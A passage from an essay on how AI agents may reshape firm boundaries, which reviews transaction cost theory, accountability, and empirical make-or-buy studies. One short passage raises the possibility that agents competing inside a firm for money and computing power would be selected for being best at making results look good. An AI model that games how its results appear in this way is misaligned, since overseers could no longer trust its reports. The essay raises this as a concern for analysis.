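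Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company staffed entirely by AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. A central model absorbs what each copy learns and sends out new copies. In Williamson's model of lost control, *a* is the share of a superior's intentions that each subordinate carries out, and in Patel's company it would be close to 1. Such a firm would have little reason to pay another firm's markup for work that its own copies could do.

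Patel is only "25% sure" that the picture is roughly right, and does not think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. Profits and losses provide an outside test that a company's internal plans need, and a company that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want. Patel also expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable once anyone can copy skilled labour. General Motors could copy an engineer as good as Tesla's, but it would not have the driving records that Tesla used to train its software. A small firm with data nobody else has could therefore still have something to sell.

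### The cost of trusting outsiders

The arguments above concern costs inside the firm. In Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, Noah Smith suggests that AI could also make markets more expensive to use. The internet encouraged outsourcing partly because it made suppliers easier to find and check, but AI makes fake suppliers easy to create. A fraudster could use it to build a website for a fake payroll company and write reviews by customers who don't exist, then disappear with the first payment. Smith cites a BBC report on foreign sellers who used AI-generated pictures and false histories to pose as family businesses in Britain. A buyer could have its own agent check every supplier, but thorough checks by a strong model cost money, which adds to transaction costs.

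Even honest AI suppliers could be hard to rely on if they change unpredictably. People's skills and character change slowly, so a company that deals with someone today has a fair idea of what to expect next month. Smith argues that AI agents have yet to show that they can keep the same goals, personality and abilities throughout a business relationship. If they can't, the buyer has to keep re-establishing trust. Smith compares this to Bitcoin, which works without banks but uses a great deal of electricity to establish trust again for every payment.

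In the earlier example of the insurer's claims, production cost 100 in-house and 90 at the contractor. If agents cut the cost of organising from 30 to 12 but fraud kept the cost of transacting at 50, handling claims in-house would cost 112 and buying the service 140. The saving from handling claims in-house would therefore rise from 10 to 28.

The point about fraud is stronger than the point about character. A company's own agents may change too, especially if it rents them from a provider that updates the underlying model. A buyer also usually signs a contract with a company, which lasts longer than any version of its software and can be sued. Smith's argument therefore applies most strongly to new and unknown suppliers, and a specialist with a long record might even benefit from the problem it describes. Smith expects a split, with a few huge companies where long-term trust matters and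 many one-person businesses elsewhere.

### Why a merged firm cannot copy the market

Williamson argued that a merger can do harm, despite the advantages of integration, because nobody can hold the owner to a policy of selective intervention. Under this policy, the owner would leave the acquired business alone except where stepping in would help. Williamson lists four promises that the policy needs: the owner will let the business keep its profits, will intervene only when there is a net gain, and will report and share that gain honestly, and the managers will look after equipment they no longer own. A larger firm also gives its staff more scope for internal politics.

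An owner with good intentions would not solve the problem. *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) compares the main explanations and finds that in all of them the owner is still there after the merger and cannot commit to staying out. In one of Crémer's own models, managers work hard because good results show that they are able. An owner who can see their ability directly will not blame a good manager for a bad result, so the manager has less reason to prevent one. An outside customer, who sees only results, gives the manager a stronger incentive. Crémer also discusses work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on employees who spend time lobbying the boss. The boss can't ignore them, because some of what they say is worth acting on.

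Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, prove a version of the result. They give the example of an outside expert whose project yields a useful by-product that the contract does not mention. The expert can bargain with the client over its price, or sell it elsewhere, and so has a reason to produce it. If the expert is an employee, the firm owns the by-product. The firm can promise a bonus equal to the price the expert would have got, but no court will enforce the promise. Both sides will keep to it only if

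largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (*S* − *S*₀)/*r*

where *S* is the value they create each year under the promise, *S*₀ is the most they could create without it, and *r* is the interest rate. If bonuses range from 0 to 50 and the interest rate is 10%, the promise has to create at least 5 more each year than the best alternative. A promise that exactly copies the market creates no more than the market does, so the right-hand side is zero or less, while the left-hand side is 50. The firm will break it.

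Baker and colleagues also show that selective intervention sometimes works. A firm can keep its promises if they lead to better results than the market would, because both sides then have something to lose. Foss (2006) adds in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?* that promises made in markets are reliably kept only where someone enforces them, and that firms may do better in countries with weak courts. Markets for AI agents are in a similar position while it remains unclear who an agent acts for and who is liable for its mistakes. That gives integrated firms an advantage, though perhaps a temporary one.

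### Agents without careers

Much of this trouble comes from people's self-interest. An AI agent with no career has no reason to lobby for promotion, and it won't slacken once its owner knows how able it is. If it works equally well without a bonus, the firm has no promise to break and the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI could make opportunism matter less in theories of the firm generally.

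It seems plausible that loyal AI agents would reduce conflict within a firm. They would do less to reduce hold-up between firms, because each agent serves its own firm. A coal mine's agent, for example, would demand a high price for low-ash coal just as the mine's human owner would. This difference is perhaps the best reason to expect firms to integrate.

But agents may not be as selfless as the argument needs. Nobody had thought to ask for the expert's by-product, and an agent will produce such things only if its training has given it the right aims in situations its developers did not foresee. Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone can be sure of that. Competition inside the firm could also bring back the old incentives. Patel suggests that an automated firm might give more money and computing power to departments with better results. The agents that spread under such a system could be those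 best at making results look good.

Agents could remove much of what made merged firms lazy and political, but people would remain, at least at the top. The owner makes three of Williamson's four promises, and replacing the managers with agents does not improve the owner's judgement about when to step in. A human manager might resist a bad order, whereas an obedient agent carries it out at once in every branch. The owner cannot solve this by writing software that keeps headquarters out, because whoever controls the software can rewrite it.

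### Oversight from headquarters

When decisions move to headquarters, so does oversight. An insurer that handled claims with its own agents would hold the files. If an agent wrongly refused a claim, the insurer could correct the agent without first working out which supplier was responsible. It could also stop every copy of a faulty agent with one instruction.

The same uniformity makes mistakes more dangerous. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent tend to make the same errors, which do not cancel out as different people's errors might. Ten claims handlers who read a policy differently will eventually notice that they disagree, but a thousand copies of one agent may all misread it in the same way, and the firm will have fewer local managers with the authority to question the result.

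*K* measures how many units the firm's systems can process, so it can rise without the people at headquarters understanding more. A director can still read only a few reports a day. Patel sees a similar gap in an automated firm, where the AI executives would know almost everything about the firm and the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that laws requiring human oversight and audits may keep some decisions where they are easiest to trace, even if another arrangement would coordinate them more efficiently.

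## The case that work moves out while responsibility stays

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, a theory paper from May 2026, Zia Hydari of the University of Pittsburgh and Farooq Muzaffar of the company Ensi.ai distinguish two boundaries of a firm, whereas forecasts of smaller and larger firms mostly treat a firm as having only one. The execution boundary separates the work a firm does itself from the work others do for it. The accountability boundary surrounds the party that answers for the work. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that AI agents can move the execution boundary outwards while the accountability boundary stays where it was.

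The argument starts from what a buyer wants. An insurer that orders a damage assessment wants a figure it can defend if the policyholder challenges it. A general-purpose AI model may supply a good figure at almost no cost, but the insurer can't safely rely on it without a record of which photographs the model used or who reviewed the result.

### Checking the work and answering for it

Verification cost is what it takes to find out whether a piece of work is correct and fit to rely on. It is low when someone can compare the result with its source, run an automatic test or check a sample. It is high when checking takes expert judgement or when gathering the evidence takes a lot of work.

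This cost alone can settle a make-or-buy decision. In an invented example, an outside agent saves the insurer 10 per item before checking. The insurer gains 9 by buying if checking the outsider's work costs 1 more than checking its own, but loses 5 if it costs 15 more because the insurer cannot see how the outsider reached its answer. Cheaper search and bargaining would not reduce this extra checking cost.

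Agents also make some results harder to check. They choose their own steps, which can differ each time they get the same request, so one good result is weaker evidence that the next will be good. Whoever has to defend a result may need a record of which tools the agent called and what it decided.

Responsibility transferability is how far the duty to answer for a result can pass to another party, such as by contract. It is separate from how much work it takes to check the result. A lawyer who has confirmed every citation in a brief is still responsible for the filing, whichever software found them.

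Hydari and Muzaffar predict that when a task is easy to check and responsibility for it can be transferred, firms will buy and sell it as a component that any agent can call. Otherwise, they expect the responsible organisation to keep the task integrated. They expect services that contain both kinds of task to split.

| Work | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
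| Document extraction | Low | Yes | Component |
| Audit sign-off | High | No | Integrated |
| Legal drafting and filing | Low to moderate for the draft, high for the filing | Not for the filing | Split |

Document extraction means pulling items such as names, dates and amounts out of forms. A customer can check a sample against the originals, and a supplier can promise a level of accuracy and redo work that falls short. But general AI models can do the job too, so the work may leave the customer's firm without going to a small specialist.

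An agent can also fetch invoices, flag odd transactions and draft an auditor's working papers. But the audit conclusion depends on judging whether the evidence is reliable and which errors are large enough to matter, and professional standards require documents that support the conclusion. Hydari and Muzaffar consider a conclusion without that support worthless, even if it is accurate.

In legal work, software can draft clauses and compare documents because a lawyer will read and edit the result. A lawyer who files a brief with a court has professional duties that no supplier can take over. In purchasing, software can similarly score a supplier's risks while named people approve the supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar cite reports that Walmart lets an automated system negotiate with suppliers, but itself sets the limits, decides when a person must step in, and controls approval.

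Economists normally call a firm integrated when it does the work itself. In this theory, an audit firm could buy every search and calculation from outsiders and still count as integrated, provided it controlled the evidence and signed the opinion. Such a firm might employ far fewer people than audit firms do today, so the theory predicts who will be responsible for work better than it predicts how large firms will be.

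### Accountability assets

Hydari and Muzaffar use the term accountability assets for whatever makes a result defensible, such as evidence trails, review routines, permissions, authoritative records and the right to sign. They build on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the other things a business needs to sell it. Their *Going Headless?*, also from May 2026, gives the example of the CT scanner. EMI developed it, but GE and Siemens had the manufacturing, hospital sales and service networks to build a large business from it. Many AI models can now summarise and draft, so Hydari and Muzaffar expect much of the profit to go to firms that can make the results defensible.

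Most of these assets are useful in only one field. The owner of an orchestrator can spread the cost of a better planning system over accountants, lawyers and hospitals, but an evidence system for audits is useless in a clinic. Hart reasoned that owners invest more when they expect to keep the returns. Hydari and Muzaffar conclude from this that specialists should control the evidence systems, because otherwise nobody would have enough reason to improve them and they would deteriorate. This is less convincing for large professions, since the owner of an orchestrator used by thousands of audit firms could profit from building an evidence system for all of them.

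### A prompt that becomes a company rule

Suppose a manager at the insurer writes a prompt telling an outside agent to approve water-damage claims under 5,000 if there are photographs, and to pass the rest to a person. It works well, and colleagues copy it. A year later the insurer lowers the official limit to 3,000 and updates its claims manual and its own software. Nobody updates the prompt, because the manager has left and nobody knows how many copies exist. The agent goes on approving claims of 4,000 that a person should have seen. The prompt that determines which claims are approved now has no owner, version history or record of tests.

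Hydari and Muzaffar call this kind of backlog rule debt, after technical debt, Ward Cunningham's term for the future work that shortcuts in software create. To clear its rule debt, the insurer has to find every copy of the prompt, make someone responsible for it, test it and bring it into line with official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar expect rule debt to build up fastest when a company hands over work that is hard to check, or that it must answer for, without keeping its earlier controls on that work. They predict that some customers will return to integrated providers once they notice the cost, which may take years.

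Rule debt is a hazard, but outsourcing is only one way to incur it. The manager could have written the same prompt for an agent that the insurer owned. Companies also relied on unwritten habits long before they had agents, and people can at least search for a written prompt. A register of instructions, with an owner and test results for each, would help whether the agent is the insurer's own or a vendor's. But with a vendor's agent, the insurer can keep such a register only if it can see all the instructions the agent follows.

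### The orchestrator's power over suppliers

Under an open protocol such as MCP, the orchestrator still chooses which tools to call, how to rank them and when to replace them. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore argue that a supplier can connect freely and still lose its customers if the orchestrator's owner builds its own version of the service or makes a rival the default.

It can also learn from the traffic. Business contracts increasingly forbid it to train models on customers' data, but it still sees which tools users choose, where those tools fail and which answers users accept. A supplier sees only the requests that reach it, and may never find out what the user wanted to achieve.

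This weakens the argument that shared protocols free suppliers from dependence on one buyer. A supplier that uses MCP can connect to any orchestrator, but if most of its users arrive through one of them, it has reason to tune its product to that orchestrator's ranking and permissions. Much of that investment would be worth little elsewhere, so the supplier is open to hold-up, like the power plant beside the coal mine. Twelve months' notice before a protocol feature is removed does not protect it from a change in ranking.

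A negotiated contract can help by giving a supplier notice of changes, limits on the use of its data and a right to audit. But even if the contract fixes the supplier's share of revenue, the orchestrator can reduce that revenue, without breaching the contract, by sending users elsewhere. Programmes can also end, as when OpenAI discontinued ChatGPT plugins, which had included a featured one in 2023 from Wolfram, a maker of mathematical software.

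Accountability assets give a supplier some protection. An orchestrator would have to reproduce an audit system's evidence and review process, as well as its calculations, to replace it. Competition could also limit the orchestrator's power, since users who can easily switch will leave one that recommends poor tools. The theory does not model competition between orchestrators, so it cannot predict how much of this power would survive.

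### How specialist firms respond

Some founders and investors urge firms that sell specialised AI for law, accounting or medicine to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interface and letting general-purpose agents deal with users. Such an agent can bring them hundreds of millions of potential users, and they no longer have to build the whole workflow themselves. Hydari and Muzaffar think this suits document extraction, the original business of Hyperscience and Rossum, but could ruin a firm whose customers pay for judgements that someone has to defend.

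Reviewers examine the evidence and approve the work on a screen in the audit software. If they start doing so inside the orchestrator, the records build up there instead. The firm that sells the software may believe it is giving up only a screen, and may not realise what else it has lost until the move is complete.

Hydari and Muzaffar advise such firms to let outside agents start work, call limited functions and ask about progress, while keeping the evidence, review and sign-off in their own systems. They also advise the firms to support several orchestrators and stay in direct contact with customers. A firm that follows this advice runs two businesses, one selling components on price and speed and the other selling accountable work on trust. Hydari and Muzaffar concede that the components may take sales from the firm's main product and confuse buyers. Customers who do everything else through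 one assistant may also resist opening a separate product just to approve the result.

### Many tiny firms and a few giants

Hydari and Muzaffar do not forecast the sizes of firms, but other writers expect growth at both extremes. Noah Smith of Noahpinion predicts a few giants because of the difficulty of trusting outsiders, and he expects many one-person businesses for a different reason. People used to start companies in groups because few individuals could judge a market, write the software and close a sale, and agents can now fill many of those gaps. But one-person businesses have been spreading in the United States since 2008, and Smith attributes part of the rise to changes in tax and health insurance law.

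Smith's argument can lead to a different choice from that of Hydari and Muzaffar. An insurer may have no reason to trust an unknown company that extracts data from claims, in which case Smith's argument favours doing the work in-house. But if the insurer can compare the results with the originals before it pays, Hydari and Muzaffar would expect it to buy the service.

Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm*, consider where AI might enter a company's organisation chart. Both work at OpenAI, and the essay appeared on 28 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* series, with a note that the views are their own. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), sets out their three scenarios:

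- AI works beneath each employee. An accountant supervises agents that do the spreadsheets, and eventually acts as the board of a small firm of agents.
- AI works beside employees, as when a vice-president at a furniture company gives a whole team's work to AI.
- AI sits between executives and staff, passing information upwards so that the executives make more of the decisions.

Asirvatham and Mokski expect parts of all three to happen. They argue that AI able to run a whole team is harder to build than a narrow tool but easier for a company to adopt, because an executive can bring it in directly. They forecast more small firms alongside giant AI holding companies. According to PyTorchKR, the essay draws on existing economic research and offers no new data.

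The scenarios make a split plausible. An employee who already directs a team of agents could leave and start a firm. AI between executives and staff would let headquarters handle more units, which in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model strengthens the case for central ownership. But a forecast that very small and very large firms will both grow is hard to refute unless it also covers the firms in between. If the split is real, mid-sized firms should lose a large share of the work. They may not lose it everywhere, because a mid-sized audit or law firm may hold accountability assets, such as records and signing rights, that a lone founder lacks and an orchestrator cannot easily copy.

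### How to test the theory

Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge that they have not tested their predictions. They chose their cases for contrast, so the cases illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it. They suggest measuring verification cost by the expert time a check takes, and responsibility transferability by the terms of contracts and the rules of professions. Researchers could then see what happens to particular tasks when a court ruling or a new certification scheme changes who is responsible. Without such a change, it is hard to separate cause from effect, because a firm that has already decided to outsource a task has reason to develop cheaper ways of checking it.

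Transaction cost theory already counts checking among the costs of using a market, so the claim about responsibility is the newer one. That claim risks being circular. If a task counts as integrated when the responsible party keeps the evidence and the sign-off, it is almost true by definition that tasks stay integrated when responsibility cannot move. A fair test would measure control of the records separately from legal duty. It could compare tasks that cost the same to check, to see whether buyers keep more control over those for which they remain responsible.

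### Warranties, certification and insurance

Responsibility may also be easier to move than the examples of auditors and lawyers suggest. A supplier can promise to pay for its mistakes, an independent body can certify its agent, and insurance can cover the remaining losses. Hydari and Muzaffar accept that such assurance can turn an integrated task into a component. In the earlier example, a certificate that cut the extra cost of checking from 15 to 4 would turn the insurer's loss of 5 into a gain of 6.

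They give the example of robo-advisers, which manage people's investments automatically. In 2017 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on what these services should disclose, what they should ask clients and how they should oversee their algorithms. But a robo-adviser is still a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to its clients, so a registered firm still answers for the work its software does. Although the example is good evidence that regulators will accept automation, it is weak evidence that responsibility can pass from one firm to another.

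Warranties and insurance move the financial loss, which may be enough when only money is at stake. An insurer can compensate a client for a bad legal brief, but the lawyer who filed it still has to answer to the court. When a profession or regulator ties a duty to a particular person, moving that duty requires a rule change. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore expect the work to move out before the responsibility does. They expect customers to again demand control of evidence, review and sign-off after a serious failure, even if they keep using outside agents for the work.

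## How well transaction cost theory has predicted what firms make and buy

The three forecasts disagree about how agents will affect costs, but all assume that these costs shape the boundaries of firms. Economists have tested that assumption since the early 1980s, mostly on physical goods such as car parts and coal. A firm that makes a part itself never finds out what buying it would have cost, so economists cannot compare the two costs directly. Instead, they look at features that should make buying expensive, such as how specialised a part is, and check whether firms make parts with those features themselves.

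### How the tests work

In a typical test, a researcher lists the inputs a firm needs and records whether the firm makes or buys each one. The researcher also rates how specialised or complex each input is, often by asking managers. A statistical model then estimates how the probability of making an input changes with each rating. The theory predicts that firms are more likely to make inputs that are more specialised or more complex.

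Monteverde and Teece ran one of the first of these tests on American car parts in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982). They reasoned that a supplier that helps to develop a part learns things that a rival would have to learn again. Because this know-how is hard to observe, they used the engineering effort that went into designing each part as a stand-in. The carmakers were significantly more likely to make parts that took more effort, and parts that only one carmaker used. Monteverde and Teece concluded that General Motors and Ford tended to design and make a part themselves when an outside developer would have gained a head start it could exploit (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022).

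In a 1984 study of the aerospace industry, Scott Masten found that firms were more likely to make a component in-house if it was highly specialised or if they classed it as complex, as Lafontaine and Slade report in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), a survey of this research. Masten also tested the combined effect of the two, which few others have done. The theory is about this combination, because a specialised part causes little trouble if a contract can describe it fully.

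Paul Joskow studied real cases like Hart's power plant beside a coal mine. He found in 1985 that American power plants built at the mouth of a mine were more likely than others to share an owner with their coal supplier. Joe Kerkvliet later estimated the costs of such plants and found that those sharing an owner with the mine ran more efficiently and made less use of their market power as its main customer.

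Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman studied the regional airlines that fly shorter routes for the major airlines. A major airline was more likely to own its regional partner where flights served one of its main hubs or the weather was bad. Bad weather forces airlines to rearrange their schedules at short notice, and a contract can hardly list every rearrangement in advance.

### The verdict of the 2007 survey

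Lafontaine and Slade grouped the tests by the feature that ties an input to one trading partner. The counts below come from their tables. "Significant" means a result this strong would occur less than one time in twenty if the feature made no difference.

| What ties the input to one partner | Results | Significant, as predicted | Significant, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
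| Knowledge and training | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assets that mainly serve one buyer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| General measures | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In total, 18 of 25 results were significant in the predicted direction, and only one was significant in the opposite direction. Some studies tested several features and appear more than once, so the 25 results are not independent. As the theory predicts, six of eight studies found that firms integrate more when products or transactions are complex, and three of four found that uncertainty led firms to make more of their inputs themselves.

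Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence "overwhelming". They also wonder whether the evidence is a little too consistent, since papers that confirm a theory may be easier to publish.

Software is closer than car parts to the work that AI agents do. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* describes a 2009 review of 191 articles on outsourcing information technology, in which Mary Lacity and colleagues found that asset specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most consistent predictors of whether a company outsourced. Companies that outsourced mainly to save money were less satisfied than those that did so for strategic reasons.

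### Shops, franchises and fast-changing fashions

Lafontaine and Slade point to two studies whose results contradict the theory. Christopher Woodruff found that footwear makers were less likely to own their shops when fashions changed often. Gordon Hanson had earlier found that clothing manufacturers integrated more with their suppliers when styles changed often. *The Headless Firm* predicts that firms will break up in fast-moving fields, which is consistent with Woodruff's finding but not with Hanson's.

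One explanation is Hart's theory that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more, since a shopkeeper's feel for what customers want matters more when tastes keep changing. The theory also fits the other contrary result, from a 2005 study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. Integration was more common where the buyer's industry spent heavily on research and less common where the supplier's did. Transaction cost theory would predict more integration in both cases, because research-intensive products are complex and hard to write contracts for.

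Franchising provides a larger body of evidence, and it bears directly on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café chain. According to Lafontaine and Slade, chains leave more outlets to independent owners when the local operator's effort matters more and when the outlets are widely scattered. They run more outlets themselves when the brand is valuable. This supports the premise that ownership depends on whose contribution matters more, but it doesn't test the claim that ownership will move to headquarters once AI has captured what local managers know.

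Hart's theory does less well on manufacturers and their suppliers. Lafontaine and Slade find that the evidence mostly favours transaction cost theory where the two theories disagree. However, few studies have set out to test Hart's theory directly, and its predictions are harder to test because they depend on whose investment becomes more productive.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

For many years the standard illustration of hold-up was a dispute between General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. In 1919 the two signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus a fixed percentage. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that when demand for closed cars soared, Fisher took advantage by using too much labour, since higher costs brought higher profits, and by refusing to build plants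 next to those of General Motors. General Motors ended the dispute by buying the rest of the company in 1926.

Coase rejected this story in 2000, although it was supposed to illustrate his own theory, and so did other researchers who went back to the records. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so Fisher was hardly an independent supplier. The critics found no good evidence of a hold-up and argued that General Motors wanted closer coordination and the continued services of the Fisher brothers. The theory does not depend on this case, and Lafontaine and Slade leave it out of their tables because most of the many articles about it are qualitative. But the dispute is a reason for caution about case studies, because researchers can see the same merger as a rescue from hold-up or as routine planning, depending on which documents they trust.

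### Plants that own their customers and sell to strangers

If firms integrate to avoid the trouble of buying, a firm that owns two successive stages of production should send goods from one to the other. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, checked this for American producers of goods. About half of the plants at the upstream end of a production chain reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm. The median plant sent them less than 1% of its shipments. Larger plants sent more, but even the average weighted by size was only 16%.

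Atalay and colleagues propose that common ownership mainly helps firms share intangible inputs, such as know-how. A company might own a steel mill and a wire factory because the same managers can run both well, and let each trade with whoever offers the best terms. If so, many mergers that look like decisions to make instead of buy have another purpose, and AI's effect on sharing know-how may matter more than its effect on purchasing. AI could strengthen or weaken this reason for common ownership, since a firm can copy a trained model to every plant it owns but can also rent the model to outsiders.

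Ownership still affects where goods go. Most earlier tests established only the direction of an effect, but Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019) estimated its size in *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* by expressing it as a distance. Plants ship less to distant places because distance adds to the costs of transport, monitoring and coordination. If they also ship more to places where their own firm has a possible customer, the effect of ownership can be measured by how much nearer a place without one would have to be to attract the same extra trade.

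The data come from a US Census survey for 2007, which recorded about 4.3 million shipments from roughly 58,000 establishments. The main analysis keeps the 35,000 or so that belonged to firms with more than one site. For each sender and each postal district, the model takes the form

expected share of the district's purchases ≈ exp(*a* + *b* × log(distance) + *c* × *s*)

where *s* is the fraction of possible customers in the district that the sender's firm owns, and *a* stands for other characteristics of the sender and the district. The estimate of *b* is close to −1, so a district twice as far away buys about half as much. The estimate of *c* is positive, so common ownership attracts shipments.

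The main result is that when a firm owns one more establishment in a district, its shipments there rise as much as they would if the district were 40% closer. Owning a possible customer in a district 500 miles away is like moving that district to 300 miles away. With *b* near −1, shipments rise by about two-thirds. The effect is larger for distant destinations, for differentiated products and for goods with a high value relative to their weight. It is also larger in industries that use a lot of information technology, although a comparison between industries cannot establish that the technology is the cause.

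Firms can value internal trade this much and still do little of it because most plants have far more potential customers outside the firm than inside it. Atalay and colleagues compare the firm's border to a national one. Porsche builds its cars in Europe but sold more than two-thirds of them elsewhere in the first half of 2019, even though exporting is costly, because many of its buyers were there. The average district in the study had about 13 establishments that might use a given plant's product, and the plant's own firm owned roughly one in a thousand of them.

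The estimate does not isolate transaction costs. Firms might prefer to ship internally to avoid haggling, to let an owner settle whatever a contract leaves open, or to avoid paying a supplier's markup. The estimate also covers only goods shipped within the United States, so it excludes work such as an insurer's claims handling.

### Weak points in the evidence

The ratings are often rough. In one study of the car industry, specificity is a score from 1 to 10. Monteverde and Teece used engineering effort as a sign of know-how, but it could equally be a sign of complexity, and Lafontaine and Slade list the result under both headings. Researchers also tend to count everything short of common ownership as a market purchase, from a one-off order to a twenty-year partnership. Many dealings between AI agents would fall in that range.

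Firms also choose much of what the researchers measure. Lafontaine and Slade give the example of petrol stations, which often change from full service to self-service at the same time as they pass from an independent dealer to the oil company. A researcher comparing stations could conclude that self-service leads to integration when the company decided on both together. Similarly, a firm that already makes a part in-house may feel free to give it an unusual design, and the specialised design would then be a result of integration.

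Part of this problem is avoided when someone other than the firm decides whether it can integrate. Some American states banned oil companies from running their own petrol stations. Lafontaine and Slade cite three studies of these bans, which found higher prices or costs and shorter opening hours afterwards. This is good evidence that integration had been useful, but weaker evidence for transaction cost theory, since prices can also rise because two separate firms each add a markup.

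Production costs also complicate the theory's predictions. As in the example of the insurer's claims, a contractor's lower production cost can outweigh its higher transaction cost. In a 1984 study of car components, Gordon Walker and David Weber found that a buyer's advantage in production costs was a much better predictor of its decision to make a part than the transaction cost measures were. Specificity can have a real but minor effect on these decisions.

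The evidence is least settled on innovation. Wolter and Veloso, in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, describe conflicting findings about how firms redraw their boundaries when technology changes. They attribute this partly to a conflict between transaction cost theory and the view that firms keep the work they are good at, and partly to studies that treat all innovations alike. They propose separating innovations that change a product's components from those that change how the components fit together. AI agents may do both, so it is risky to apply findings about either kind of innovation to them.

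### A ranking without a cut-off

Most tests compare different inputs at one point in time. Forecasts about AI concern the same inputs before and after a change in costs, and far fewer studies follow firms through such a change.

Suppose an insurer ranks ten activities by how specific they are to its business and does the top four itself. The evidence gives good reason to expect firms to keep activities near the top of such a list. If agents make markets much cheaper to use, the insurer might keep only the top two. If they do more to cut the cost of organising work inside the firm, it might keep eight. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so a test that compares activities would confirm the theory each time, but the insurer could not have used it to predict where the cut-off would move.

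Even the cut-off would not determine the size of the firm. An insurer that keeps two activities in-house may serve fifty million customers, while one that keeps eight may serve a single town. The record therefore supports predictions about which activities firms will integrate much better than predictions about firm size. The tests support the prediction in *The Headless Firm* that specific investments will hold activities together, but not its forecast of many small specialists or the opposing forecast of a few giants.

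This record supports Hydari and Muzaffar's theory less than it might seem to. Lafontaine and Slade include hard-to-verify quality among the conditions under which transaction cost theory predicts that firms will make things themselves. But the make-or-buy tests they tabulate cover specificity, complexity and uncertainty, and none measures the cost of checking the work or who is accountable for it.

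## What computers and the internet did to firm boundaries

Computers and the internet made coordination cheaper across the economy, so studies of the firms that adopted them offer evidence on whether firms' boundaries expand or contract when coordination costs fall.

### A forecast from the 1980s

Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, predicted that information technology would lead to more use of markets and less coordination by managers. They argued that markets usually have lower production costs, because many buyers share a supplier's equipment, but higher coordination costs, because buyers have to compare suppliers and guard against being cheated. Cheaper information reduces coordination costs everywhere, but it helps markets more because their coordination costs are higher. For the same reason, a 60% cut in both coordination costs made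 the contractor cheaper for the insurer's claims.

Malone and colleagues expected exceptions for products that suit only one buyer or are hard to describe. They thought technology would shrink these exceptions, since flexible machinery makes custom products cheaper and electronic links make complicated specifications easier to send. They counted a buyer with a single outside supplier as a hierarchy, so their forecast is partly about competition. A firm could move towards markets, in their sense, by adding a second supplier, without handing over any of its own work.

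Malone and colleagues' main example was the airline industry. After computerised reservation systems arrived, the share of bookings made through travel agents rather than the airlines' own sales departments rose from 35% to 70%. United Airlines' first system let agents book only United flights. American Airlines responded with a system that covered every airline but listed American's flights first, and United copied it. Other airlines and the regulator eventually made both companies stop favouring their own flights. Malone and colleagues expected the same in other industries, and even imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would choose flights by each traveller's own rules. The airline case is mildly reassuring about orchestrators that rank their owners' services first, although competition alone did not solve the problem.

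### Smaller firms and more outsourcing

Malone later helped test the forecast. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared American industries' spending on information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Average firm size fell after industries invested, with the largest drop two to three years later. But average size is an indirect measure of what firms do themselves, because it falls both when firms hand work to suppliers and when many small firms enter an industry.

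Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries*, measured vertical integration using eight years of data on 549 large firms. Firms that used more information technology were substantially less integrated and slightly more diversified. Cause and effect are hard to separate because firms that were already less integrated also had more use for the technology.

Evidence from France is better on this point. Broadband reached different parts of the country at different times in the 2000s, so Bergeaud and colleagues (2023) could study how firms changed after they got it. Connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations, according to a summary quoted in Noah Smith's Noahpinion. These firms were buying services they might once have hired people to provide, as Malone and colleagues would have predicted.

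### Two computers for trucks

These studies treat information technology as one thing. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found a case in which they could separate two of its uses. An American company with goods to move can send them in its own trucks or hire a carrier. From the late 1980s, truck owners could install either of two kinds of on-board computer:

- A trip recorder stores the truck's speed, idling time and stops. The owner sees the data only when the driver returns, so the device helps with monitoring but not with planning the next load.
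- An electronic vehicle management system records the same things, but also reports the truck's location in real time and lets the office send messages to the driver. It therefore helps with both monitoring and matching trucks to loads.

Monitoring matters because many drivers do more than drive. A driver who delivers groceries may also unload, sort and put away the boxes. Customers value this service, but it makes the driver harder to manage, since someone who lingers over the boxes can make up the time by speeding. It also makes the next load harder to arrange. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but needed a window of two to three hours if the driver had a lot of other work.

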